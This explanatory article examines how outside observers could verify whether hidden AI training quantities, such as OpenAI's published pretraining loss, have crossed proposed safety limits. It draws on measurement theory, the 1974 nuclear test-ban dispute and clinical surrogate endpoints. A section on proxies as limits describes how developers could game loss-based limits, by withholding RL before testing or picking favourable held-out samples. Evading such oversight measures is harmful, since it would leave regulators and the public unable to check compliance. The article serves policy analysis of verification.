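# Checking from outside whether a hidden training quantity has crossed a threshold

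## Hidden training quantities and the claims made about them

A hidden training variable is a quantity that belongs to the training process of an AI model and is recorded, if at all, only in the developer's own systems, where nobody else can read it. Examples include how well a large model predicted text before it became a product, how many arithmetic operations its training used, and how much faster the company's researchers work with AI than without it. Developers make public claims about these quantities, some laws depend on them, and since late 2026 there have been proposals to tie limits on AI development to them. Outside observers, meaning everyone who does not control the training run, then have to decide whether a quantity has passed a given threshold.

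Much of the current discussion began on 22 November 2026, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The post opens with a chart of OpenAI's pretraining loss, which Pachocki also calls log-perplexity, from GPT-3.5 onwards. Cotra and Denain (2026) count 13 models on the chart, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the research organisation METR. Laboratories usually keep such figures private. Pachocki wrote that publishing them "took some consideration" because they give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this concern.

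Pachocki also proposed that developers adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and commit not to cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain on OpenAI's alignment blog that the company monitors this text to catch misbehaviour that actions and final answers alone might not reveal. Pachocki expects current auditing methods to get worse as models improve. He also doubts that work on monitoring can keep pace with pretraining, where he thinks AI-driven research could lead to many rapid advances as soon as 2027.

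Pachocki's proposal does not yet include a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that he wants an industry standard to set the first limit and what developers must achieve before they pass it, with a framework for successive limits to follow. Anthropic published a reply on 4 December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), together with its own loss curve. Kaplan interprets the proposal as one that each laboratory could adopt individually.

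### Base models and held-out text

A language model handles text as a string of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns from an enormous body of text to predict each token from the ones before it. The resulting base model is good at continuing text but not yet much use as an assistant. Developers then train it further, mainly with reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards the model for successful outputs such as a correct answer to a science problem or a working program. Customers get the product of both stages, but pretraining loss describes only the first, and Kaplan stresses that it does not depend on RL.

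This is the attraction for Pachocki, who thinks of pretraining as the step that creates a model's capabilities, and of prompting, finetuning and RL as ways to draw them out. He grants that algorithmic progress can blur the line between the phases. That matters for any limit on "the base model", because the limit needs a definite moment at which the base model is finished.

A fair test of prediction requires held-out data, which is text the developer has kept out of training. Otherwise a model could score well on passages it had memorised. Public text is hard to hold out because copies of it appear all over the web, so a company's private code is much safer. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes OpenAI staff who call their internal codebase "a very good held out" for this reason, and who joke that a model "is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single repository that holds a company's code). Because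 the code is private, outsiders cannot rerun the test, and they have only OpenAI's word that the code stayed out of the training data of all 13 models.

### Loss and perplexity

Cross-entropy loss is the average penalty a model pays for failing to foresee the next token. For a text of N tokens the formula is

L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

where p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token before seeing it, p₂ the probability it gave to the second, and so on. A token that the model predicted with certainty adds nothing to the loss. One that it thought very unlikely adds a great deal. Perplexity is e raised to the power L.

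If the model gives the three tokens in a fragment of code probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the natural logarithms are −0.693, −1.386 and −0.223, which add up to −2.303. Dividing by three and dropping the minus sign gives a loss of 0.768, and raising e to that power gives a perplexity of 2.15. The model did about as well as someone guessing among 2.15 equally likely tokens at each step. Loss and perplexity carry the same information, and lower is better for both, so people use the names loosely. OpenAI's published figures are values of L.

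Converting OpenAI's losses into perplexities requires knowing which logarithm OpenAI used. The tutorial *understanding perplexity in language model evaluation* uses natural logarithms, while Lambert, in *Perplexity of a probability distribution*, writes perplexity as 2 raised to the power of the entropy, which requires base-2 logarithms. With base 2, the loss in the example is 1.11 instead of 0.77, although the predictions and the perplexity are the same. OpenAI probably used natural logarithms, but this is inferred from their being the default in machine-learning software. GPT-3.5's loss of about 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of 2.69 if OpenAI used natural logarithms and 1.99 if it used base 2. The difference is serious for a shared limit, because a laboratory that computed in base 2 and copied a limit of 0.8 from one that used natural logarithms would be holding itself to 0.55 on the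 other laboratory's scale.

The loss also depends on how the tokenizer cuts text into tokens. If a second tokenizer merged two of the three tokens in the example, and a model still gave the whole fragment a probability of one in ten, the total penalty of 2.303 would spread over two tokens. The loss would rise to 1.15, although the model predicted the text equally well. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, therefore expects that laboratories may have to report bits per byte, which is the total loss in base 2 divided by the text's length in bytes. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi quotes him and also relays a concern that OpenAI's own series may not correct for the new tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o.

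The loss also cannot fall to zero on real text, because code contains choices of name and wording that no predictor could foresee. OpenAI does not know how much of its codebase consists of such choices. Pachocki warned, as quoted in Mint's *Explained*, that near this unknown floor progress will appear to slow while "smaller gains on perplexity will correspond to larger leaps in model intelligence".

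### OpenAI's series

The losses for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and the levels of 0.8 and below come from Pachocki's text. Kaplan cites the values in between in his reply, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* from IT之家. The perplexities assume natural logarithms.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Ability that OpenAI ties to this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | fluent conversation |
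| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | productive use of a chain of thought |
| GPT-4o and o1 | about 0.904 | 2.47 | – |
| o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 | – |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | – |
| Recent models | below 0.8 | below 2.23 | "transformative capabilities" in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| A model that OpenAI set to work on open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 2.14 | "groundbreaking results" |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.7 | 1.97 to 2.01 | further transformative capabilities, of unknown kind |

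*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes the chart as ending with GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased internal model. Mowshowitz notes that little changed for most of the period, with GPT-5.2 close to GPT-4, a model almost three years older, and that the fall resumed substantially only with GPT-5.3. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the released models and found a fall of about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as steep. Going from 0.76 to the middle of Pachocki's next window would take a little over five months at the newer rate and more than three years at the older one. The five-month figure is a rough guide at best, because the second line is based on less than a year of models.

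OpenAI ran certain base models over a certain body of code and computed the average penalty per token. Somebody with the same models, code and tokenizer could check the figures by repeating the computation. The abilities in the right-hand column of the table were not part of this measurement. Anyone who used GPT-3.5 could see that it could hold a conversation, but the claim that it could do so *because* its loss had reached 0.99 is Pachocki's interpretation, made after the fact. He says that it "was not at all clear a priori" that these abilities would appear at these levels.

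The mathematics case mixes an observation with a causal claim. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year when, Pachocki reports, it "upgraded to a model of log-perplexity ~0.76" and began to get results. The order of events is an observation, though only OpenAI's staff could make it. The suggestion that the lower loss caused the results is a causal claim, and Mowshowitz objects that loss and mathematical skill would move together anyway while everything about the models was improving. For example, RL may have improved between the old model and the new one without changing the loss.

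OpenAI's account of why the curve bent in 2026 is also an interpretation. In a footnote paraphrased by The Free Press Journal, the company credits mainly long-term research and investment in computing power, and automation only in part. Pachocki says he does not know what abilities will appear in the window of 0.68 to 0.7 and that OpenAI may not be testing for them today, so the forecast would be hard to prove wrong. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that loss can be unsuitable for choosing between models. This and other general objections to loss as a measure of quality do not affect the factual question of whether a given loss fell below a given value.

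### The form of a threshold claim

That factual question has the general form of whether a variable V had passed a value T by a date t. A threshold claim is a statement that it had. For example, "An OpenAI base model had a loss below 0.8 by 22 November 2026" is a threshold claim that follows directly from what Pachocki published. Threshold claims can also be about training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Some laws place duties on developers whose models exceed a set amount, and IT之家 reports Kaplan as saying that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A statement that AI had doubled the speed of a company's AI research by a certain month would also be a threshold claim.

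Each part of the formula can be ambiguous. For loss, V is incomplete until the developer names the held-out text, the tokenizer, the base of the logarithm and the point in training at which it ran the test. T needs a margin of error. GPT-4o and o3 differ by about 0.002 in the series above, and OpenAI concedes that its held-out set is small, so if a limit fell between two models that close, which side each landed on might depend on which files were in the sample. The date is also ambiguous. OpenAI's chart places models by the date of release or evaluation, but the loss crossed any given value earlier, during training, on a date the chart does not show.

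A more precise version of the claim might read: "The base model of GPT-X, at the end of pretraining and before any RL, had a loss below 0.80 (natural logarithm, OpenAI's tokenizer, this snapshot of code) on or before 1 June." An auditor with access could find this false, but couldn't do the same for "Our models have entered a new regime of intelligence" because it doesn't specify anything to check.

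Compliance with a limit on development is a negative claim. A company that has promised to stay above a loss of 0.7 must be able to show that none of its models has gone below it. One good measurement can establish that a threshold was crossed, but to rule out a crossing, an observer has to account for every training run the company has made, including those for models it never released, such as the last one on OpenAI's chart. A developer close to a limit also has reason to report too high a loss, while one courting customers or investors would rather people believe its loss is low.

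### What different outsiders can see

Most people who judge these claims rely on the developer's public posts and charts, and on analyses that others build from them. They can check whether the published numbers agree with one another and with the company's earlier statements, and if two or more companies publish, they can compare the curves. They can't control when the evidence is published. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic, which had recently gone public, would probably have to wait until its legal quiet period ended on 14 December to release its losses, but the curve came out ten days earlier.

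Someone who uses a model through its API, the interface through which programs send it queries, can run their own experiments, choosing the questions, repeating them, and comparing one model with its predecessor. But they are normally testing the finished product after RL, and can do so only once the company releases it. They can measure ability directly but have to infer the loss, unless the developer publishes the base weights (the numbers that make up the trained network). Anyone with enough computing power can then calculate the loss on a text of their choice.

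With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft ran its own base model, MAI-2 Base, on OpenAI's evaluation set and reported a loss of 0.819, in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Suleyman considers the numbers directly comparable because the two companies use the same tokenizer, and he calls Microsoft's access to the set "a special case". The result shows that a second company can run the same evaluation, but Microsoft did not independently measure OpenAI's models, so the losses for those models are still OpenAI's own figures.

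An inspector at the data centre would see the number and type of chips, the power they draw, and the hours they run. These help in estimating training compute but are of little use for estimating loss, because two companies can use the same number of operations and end up with base models of different quality if one has better algorithms or data.

Evaluators with access to a company's internal records come closest to the hidden quantity. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's staff worked at Anthropic to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to their report, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, the evidence Anthropic showed them included metrics on pretraining and RL, the computing power used for each, benchmark results for internal models and forecasts for future ones. METR also interviewed people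 at the company. Anthropic kept the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk and to disclose that they relied on redacted material. It warned that the public would therefore have to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal, and that even people who had seen the redacted evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

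## When a proxy can show that a threshold was crossed

An outside observer who cannot read a hidden training variable has to infer it from something it affects. A model with a lower pretraining loss tends to answer more benchmark questions correctly, for instance, so a benchmark score can serve as a proxy for the loss. But scores also rise for other reasons, such as more RL. An equation keeps these influences apart:

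Y = a + bV + W + e

Y is the proxy, V is the hidden variable, W is the combined effect of all other causes, and e is random noise. The constant b is how much Y changes when V rises by one unit, and a is the value of Y when V, W and e are all zero. Psychologists call V a latent variable and use nearly the same equation for personality tests. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) models the answer to a test item as X = α + λξ + ε, where ξ might be a person's true extraversion and λ, called the "loading", corresponds to b.

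Suppose a model with a loss of 0.70 scores 60 points on a benchmark, and each further fall of 0.01 in the loss adds one point. Then a is 130 and b is −100, so an observer who sees a score of 61 can infer a loss of (130 − 61)/100 = 0.69. If chance moves the score by about 2 points between runs, the inferred loss has an error of about 0.02. If the developer then gains 3 points by improving its RL without changing the base model, the inferred loss will be 0.03 too low, and it will be 0.03 too high for a model that scores 3 points lower because it had less RL than usual. If the benchmark were half as sensitive to the loss, the same changes in score would produce errors twice as large, because the observer divides by b.

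Estimating a and b requires models whose loss is known. An outsider could use open-weight models, or the few losses that developers have published. *The Measurement Revolution* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026), a review for economists, defines validation as anchoring a measure to explicit, observable criteria rather than arguing informally that a proxy is reasonable. If researchers have both the proxy and the true value for a random sample of cases, they can learn the proxy's errors and correct for them, however biased the proxy is. But developers choose which losses to publish, so the published losses are not a random sample, and the observer has to assume that models with unpublished losses behave like those with published ones.

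### Convergent and discriminant validity

Some hidden variables have no true value to check a proxy against. A developer can read its pretraining loss from a log file, but even the company itself has only indirect measures of how much AI speeds up its research. Psychologists have this problem with nearly everything they study. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) called such a quantity a construct, an attribute that researchers postulate and assume is reflected in test performance. They argued that trust in a test of a construct should rest on a pattern of relationships, which a theory must specify in advance. They called the theory's system of laws a nomological network.

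Their example is a "test X" that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when an examiner tells them they have failed. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. In further studies, it correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, which fits the first reading. It has almost no correlation with social class or vocational aims, which makes the ambition reading hard to defend. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, named these two kinds of evidence. Convergent validity means that different measures of the same thing agree, and discriminant validity means that a measure agrees less well with measures of other things.

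Cronbach and Meehl also showed how to put rough bounds on validity. Suppose a creativity test correlates 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, and creativity is defined as independent of knowledge. Then at least 16% of the reliable variation in scores (0.40 squared) is irrelevant to creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that does require creativity, a tentative lower bound on the relevant share is 36% (0.60 squared). The relevant share is then between 36% and 84%. That range is wide, but it is more useful than a verdict that the test "is valid", which they thought was the wrong thing to ask for.

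Agreement between measures is stronger evidence when the measures use different methods. Campbell and Fiske cite a 1937 study of hunger and thirst in rats, each measured with both an activity wheel and an obstruction box. On the wheel, hunger and thirst correlated 0.87 with each other, about as well as each correlated with itself on a repeat test. Hunger on the wheel and hunger in the box correlated only 0.48, so the wheel scores mostly reflected something specific to how rats behave on wheels.

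AI benchmarks have the same weakness. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared how 48 benchmarks ranked 53 models. Rankings on reasoning benchmarks agreed with rankings on knowledge benchmarks about as closely as reasoning benchmarks agreed with each other. They also tested whether a single underlying ability could predict models' answers on two benchmarks. For pairs of one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark, allowing two separate abilities improved the predictions by only 0.011, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The improvement was 0.062 when the pair covered refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, which are meant to be different things.

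Sharing a format predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than sharing a concept did, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138 in a regression on both. When the researchers divided formats only by whether another language model scored the answers, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the positive effect of sharing a concept disappeared. Three benchmarks with the same format that all indicate a crossing are therefore weaker confirmation than they seem, because they probably share much of their W.

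These results can be read more favourably for loss, because Desai and colleagues did not separate out general ability, which may drive most of the scores and might be exactly what pretraining improves. Kearns's Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025), offers some evidence on this. It extends the equation to several hidden capabilities, each with a loading on every benchmark. Two benchmarks meant to measure the same capability must then both have positive loadings on it (convergent validity), and a benchmark meant for something else must have a smaller one (discriminant validity). When Kearns fitted the standard version to 19 tasks from a public leaderboard, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. The number of parameters, the usual measure of a model's size, explained 47% of the differences between models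 on that factor. He also reviews two earlier analyses, in which size explained 25% of a similar general factor across 591 models and about half across 29 models.

So a general score carries information about at least one training variable, but half or more of its variation comes from other sources. Kearns tried to improve on this by including size in the model and letting scores follow an S-shaped curve as capabilities grow. The two largest factors then accounted for 41% and 36%, but the curve alone produced almost the same split, so including size was not what broke up the dominant factor. In predicting scores on unseen tasks, his model had an average squared error of 1.16, against 1.47 for an existing method that condenses the scores into a few components without using size, but a difference that large could easily have arisen by chance. Size is also an easier case than loss, since developers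 of open models publish it.

Longer chains of inference are weaker still. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, considers an evaluation that loses 30% of its validity when a program generates the tasks, 20% when another program simulates the users, and 25% at the marking stage. Multiplying what is left gives 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 42%. Caban presents this as a conceptual bound, not a theorem, and it assumes that the stages fail independently. An observer who infers a general ability from a score, and then a model's loss from that ability, should still expect a similar decline in validity.

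### Why thresholds are harder than trends

Suppose the limit is a loss of 0.70, a developer's model is really at 0.69, and the observer uses the invented benchmark, whose error has a standard deviation of 0.02. The model is past the limit by half a standard deviation, so if the errors are normally distributed, the proxy will read below 0.70 about 69% of the time and miss the crossing the other 31%. It would also wrongly flag a compliant model at 0.71 about 31% of the time. Now suppose the proxy also reads 0.03 too high, perhaps because this developer used less RL than the developers whose models the observer used to estimate a and b. The readings then centre on 0.72, and the proxy detects the crossing only about 16% of the time.

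More testing reduces the noise but not the bias. Averaging four independent readings halves the random error to 0.01. The observer then detects the crossing 84% of the time with the unbiased proxy but about 2% of the time with the biased one, because averaging clusters the biased results more tightly around the wrong value.

A trend is easier to detect than a threshold crossing. Subtracting one reading from another taken a year later removes any constant bias, so the observer doesn't need to know a. At the recent rate that Cotra and Denain estimated for OpenAI, the loss falls by about 0.156 in a year. The error of the difference is about 0.028, so the fall would be clear. At the older rate of 0.022 a year, it would not be clear after one year, but the observer could wait longer. Waiting doesn't help the observer tell whether a particular model is at 0.69 or 0.71. That requires knowing the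 starting point of the scale to within about 0.01, and even a developer's own loss figure can be off by more than that if it comes from a different tokenizer.

Sühr and colleagues describe measurement invariance, the condition under which a calibration carries over from one group to another. It holds if people with the same level of the trait have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. A weaker version, metric invariance, requires equal loadings but allows the intercepts to differ. They study personality tests written for humans and given to language models, but the distinction matters just as much between one laboratory's models and another's. If open-weight models and a closed laboratory's models share the loading b but not the intercept a, an outsider can work out how far the laboratory's loss has fallen but not whether it has passed 0.70.

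### The 150-kiloton precedent

The United States and the Soviet Union argued for years over a threshold claim with this defect. On 3 July 1974, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited underground nuclear weapon tests with yields above 150 kilotons. The Americans could not measure the yield of a Soviet test directly, so their main proxy was the magnitude of the seismic waves recorded at stations outside the Soviet Union.

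Magnitude rises with the logarithm of the yield, and the Americans knew the relationship well at their own test site in Nevada. Nevada, however, lies over hot rock that absorbs much of the energy of short seismic waves. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, lies on old, cold and stable rock that lets them through. Formulas that seismologists later fitted show the size of the problem:

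Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

Semipalatinsk: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

A 150-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of about 5.68 in Nevada and 6.08 at Semipalatinsk. Anyone who put 6.08 into the Nevada formula would get about 470 kilotons and conclude that the Soviet Union had tested at about three times the limit. The two formulas have similar slopes, so most of the error comes from the difference between their intercepts.

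American analysts knew they had to correct for geology but disagreed about how much. From 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty. Lynn Sykes of Columbia University and other seismologists replied that, with a proper correction, the tests were consistent with a 150-kiloton limit. The treaty's protocol required each side to hand over data on the geology of its test sites and the yields of some past tests for calibration, but only when the two countries exchanged ratifications. The Senate did not approve the treaty until 1990, so for most of the dispute the Americans lacked the data that could have narrowed it.

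In 1988 the two governments agreed on a Joint Verification Experiment. American and Soviet scientists measured one explosion in Nevada on 17 August and one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. They ran a cable down a hole close to the bomb and timed how quickly the shock wave crushed it. That speed depends on the yield, and much less on what lies between the site and a distant seismometer. Seismic stations recorded the same explosions, so the Americans had both a yield measured at the site and a seismic magnitude for the Semipalatinsk test, and could use them to check their correction. A new protocol in 1990 gave each side the right to make these close-in measurements of the other's larger tests, and the treaty entered into force that December.

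The equivalent for pretraining loss would be for an inspector to read one model's true loss from a company's records while outsiders run their proxy on the same model. One such pair of measurements would go a long way toward fixing the value of *a* for that company. But it would go out of date sooner than the value for Kazakhstan, where the rock stayed the same from one test to the next, because developers change their data, algorithms and RL with every generation of models. The two governments had also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, because even the country doing the testing could not predict a yield exactly. A limit on loss would need a similar allowance, since developers can't predict the final loss of a training run exactly either.

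### Surrogate endpoints

A correlation can hold in every observed case and still fail when someone intervenes. Medical researchers learned this from surrogate endpoints, which are quick measurements, such as blood pressure or tumour size, that stand in for outcomes such as death. Heart attack patients who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, and in the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs to suppress those beats. A large trial then tested two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in patients whose extra beats the drugs had been able to suppress. According to Journal Watch, after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, against 26 of the 743 on placebo, so the death rate was more than twice as high on the drugs even though the proxy had improved.

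Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict test for when a substitution is safe. He would call a measurement a surrogate only if a valid test of whether the treatment affects the measurement is also a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. He turned this into two conditions. Writing T for the true outcome, S for the surrogate and x for the treatment, they amount to

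P(T | S, x) = P(T | S)

P(T | S) ≠ P(T)

Prentice's own version uses the rate of deaths or other events at each moment of the trial. The inequality requires the surrogate to carry some information about the outcome, which any correlated measurement does. The equation is much harder to meet, because it requires that once you know the surrogate, learning which treatment the patient had doesn't change your prediction of the outcome. The heart drugs failed because they influenced survival by some route other than the extra beats. Fleming and DeMets, in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials*, say that a treatment's effect on the surrogate must reliably predict its effect on the outcome. Molenberghs (2002) notes that Prentice's conditions are difficult to verify, and that they match his definition exactly only when the endpoints are binary.

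So a surrogate can be good for some comparisons and useless for others. Prentice suggested that blood pressure might stand in for heart disease in a trial comparing two blood pressure drugs, but probably not in a trial of drugs that lower cholesterol. Smoking records might be enough to compare two educational campaigns against lung cancer, but would be useless for testing a pill that prevents cancer in smokers.

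For an observer who infers loss from benchmark scores, the "treatment" is whatever the developer changed between one model and the next. The equation would then require models with the same score to have the same loss on average, whether the developer reached that score through better pretraining or more RL. That is false, since RL can raise the score without changing the loss. The score can still be a fair surrogate among models that differ only in their pretraining, so the observer needs to know something about how the developer trained each model.

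Pachocki's proposed limit also has a surrogate problem, because it uses loss to stand in for dangerous ability. Even a perfectly verified loss would be a poor guide if two models at the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do. GPT-4o and o1 have about the same loss in OpenAI's series, yet o1, which OpenAI trained with RL to reason at length, was far better at competition mathematics. Prentice advised adding measurements until the surrogate captures the missing route. For a cancer that has come back, he would also record where it returned. Pachocki's phrase "perplexity and other measurements" could include the same remedy, for example a separate limit on RL.

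### When the proxy becomes the limit

So far, W has been a by-product of how developers train their models. A limit gives them a reason to change it deliberately. Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. He was describing the relationship between interest rates and the money supply in Britain, which stopped holding when policymakers started to rely on it. People now call this Goodhart's law and apply it to any measure that becomes a target.

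Psychologists had already encountered this problem with test coaching. Cronbach and Meehl discuss a distinction that Harold Gulliksen drew. If coaching raises a pupil's test score and also improves the pupil's schoolwork, the test responded to something real. If it raises only the score, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning. In the equation, the first kind of coaching works through V and the second through W.

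A developer under a limit on loss wants to appear *less* advanced. If regulators infer the loss from a benchmark, the developer can lower its score by leaving out some RL on that type of question until after the test. In the example above, a drop of 3 points would cut the chance of detection from 69% to 16%, the same effect as the accidental bias of 0.03. If regulators use the loss itself, the developer can keep the base model's loss just above the limit and put its effort into RL. It would then comply with the limit, but the limit would no longer restrain the capabilities it was meant to restrain.

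A developer can evade a threshold without making its model worse. Suppose it can choose among five defensible samples of held-out code, each with an independent error of 0.02. If the true loss is 0.69, the chance that at least one sample gives a loss above 0.70 is about 84%. The developer can publish only that result and report it accurately. A regulator can prevent this by fixing the text, tokenizer and moment of measurement before training starts. Stopping a developer from lowering its benchmark scores is harder, because nobody can list in advance all the ways to do it. The regulator can at least prefer proxies that are hard to manipulate, or use several that are affected by different things besides the hidden quantity, so that a developer would have to shift all of them together.

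### Lag and false alarms

A valid proxy may still come too late. If t₀ is the moment the loss crosses the threshold, t₁ the moment the developer measures it, t₂ the release of the model and t₃ the moment an outside tester can announce the crossing, the lag is

t₃ − t₀ = (t₁ − t₀) + (t₂ − t₁) + (t₃ − t₂)

The delay before internal measurement is usually the shortest. If the developer evaluates the model every two weeks during training, a crossing goes undetected for one week on average, though if the limit is defined at the end of pretraining, a crossing can't be detected until then. The delay before release includes RL, safety testing and commercial decisions, all of which the developer controls. Outside testing adds to that delay. If the developer keeps a model to itself, as with the last one on OpenAI's chart, API users can never test it.

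Suppose, for illustration, that measurement takes one week, release another 17 and outside testing six. The tester would then announce 24 weeks late that the developer's loss had fallen to 0.70. If the loss has kept falling at 0.156 a year, the developer's newest base model is by then at about 0.63. An outside limit meant to keep the loss from falling below 0.70 would therefore have to trigger at about 0.77. A developer can remove most of the lag by publishing each measurement when it makes it, or by letting an evaluator see it then.

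The tester's part of the delay depends on how many false alarms the tester can accept. Statisticians have studied this trade-off since the 1950s, originally to detect when a factory machine had gone out of adjustment. The standard method, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps a running total. Each new reading raises the total if it fits the shifted level better than the old level, and lowers it if it fits worse. The tester resets the total to zero whenever it drops below zero, and raises the alarm when it exceeds a fixed limit.

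The more rarely the tester wants false alarms, the higher the alarm has to be set. The required height is about the natural logarithm of the average time between false alarms, which gives

expected delay ≈ ln(time between false alarms) / I

where I is the information per observation, the average amount by which one reading raises the total after a real change. For a shift of size d in readings with normally distributed errors of standard deviation s, I is d²/(2s²). With the error of 0.02 from before, the formula gives the delays below, counted in observations. It is accurate when false alarms are very rare and tends to overstate the delay for small shifts, so the table also has values from a refinement by the statistician David Siegmund, which allows for the resets to zero.

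| Fall in loss | Information per observation | False alarm every 100 observations: formula | Refined | False alarm every 1,000: formula | Refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.125 | 37 | 15 | 55 | 31 |
| 0.04 | 2 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 3.3 |

A tester who gets one reading a month and accepts a false alarm about every eight years would, on average, notice a fall of 0.04 in a little over two months. A fall of 0.01 would take 15 months to notice, and the developer might have replaced the model by then. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about one reading to the wait for the large fall but doubles the wait for the small one. Halving the proxy's error from 0.02 to 0.01 would cut the 15-month wait to about six months.

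These delays assume that each reading brings independent evidence. Ten benchmarks run on the same model do not count as ten readings if they share a format and are all affected by the same RL training. The method also detects a change relative to the developer's starting level, so a tester needs to know that level to say that the loss passed 0.70. An RL improvement worth 4 points on the invented benchmark would trigger the alarm just as fast as a fall of 0.04 in the loss, so the tester would also need a measurement that RL and pretraining affect differently.

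## Training experiments in which the hidden quantity is known

The last few calculations assumed that an invented benchmark gained one point for every fall of 0.01 in the loss. People who train their own models can check whether real scores follow a hidden quantity that closely. They save copies of the network during training, called checkpoints, and measure both the hidden quantity and the score for each one. In some of these experiments the score moved with the loss almost perfectly, but in others it was no better than guessing for most of the run, even though the network was learning all along.

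### Learning that test scores miss

Small networks sometimes get all their training examples right and then, much later, suddenly begin to solve examples that were not in the training set. Alethea Power and colleagues described this in 2022 and named it grokking. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues worked out what happens inside one such network before the sudden improvement.

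Researchers trained a one-layer transformer, a tiny version of the networks behind language models, to add numbers modulo 113. This works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 gives 37. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right, but its test accuracy stayed low until around step 10,000 and then rose to nearly 100%.

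The finished network adds by rotation. It places each number at an angle on a circle, so that adding two numbers means adding their angles. On one of its circles, each unit is worth 14/113 of a full turn, or about 45 degrees. For each candidate answer c, the network computes

cos(2π × 14 × (a + b − c) / 113)

which is largest when c is correct. Wrong answers can come close on a single circle, so the network adds up the results from five circles with different step sizes, or frequencies. When the researchers removed those five frequencies, performance fell to chance. Removing all the others slightly improved it.

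Once the researchers knew the mechanism, they could go back through the run and measure how much of it was present at earlier points. "Excluded loss" is the loss on the training pairs after the five frequencies are deleted from the network's output. It stays low while the network relies on memory and rises once it relies on rotation. "Restricted loss" is the loss when only the five frequencies remain.

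| Steps | Internal measures | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | excluded loss falls as the network memorises | high |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | excluded loss rises, restricted loss starts to fall, weights shrink | flat |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | restricted loss keeps falling, weights shrink sharply | drops suddenly |

The excluded loss began to rise about 8,000 steps before the test loss fell. Someone who could only test the network on new sums would have noticed nothing during those steps, which made up 85% of the run before the test loss fell.

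But nobody could have computed either measure at step 5,000, because both depend on the five frequencies, which the researchers found by taking the finished network apart. Nanda and colleagues also say that they cannot predict from such measures when a jump will come. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, reports that researchers typically derive such measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Researchers can compute the total size of the weights without knowing the mechanism, and it also fell before the jump. However, weight decay, a routine part of training that shrinks the weights, can lower this total even when the network is learning nothing new.

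The delay also depends on training choices. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never grokked, and with enough training data the delay disappeared. Varma and colleagues (2023), as described in the same review, explain grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit, which weight decay favours because it is more efficient. They used this theory to correctly predict "ungrokking", in which a network that had generalised goes back to memorising after further training on too little data. A test of one checkpoint can therefore show an ability that a later checkpoint lacks.

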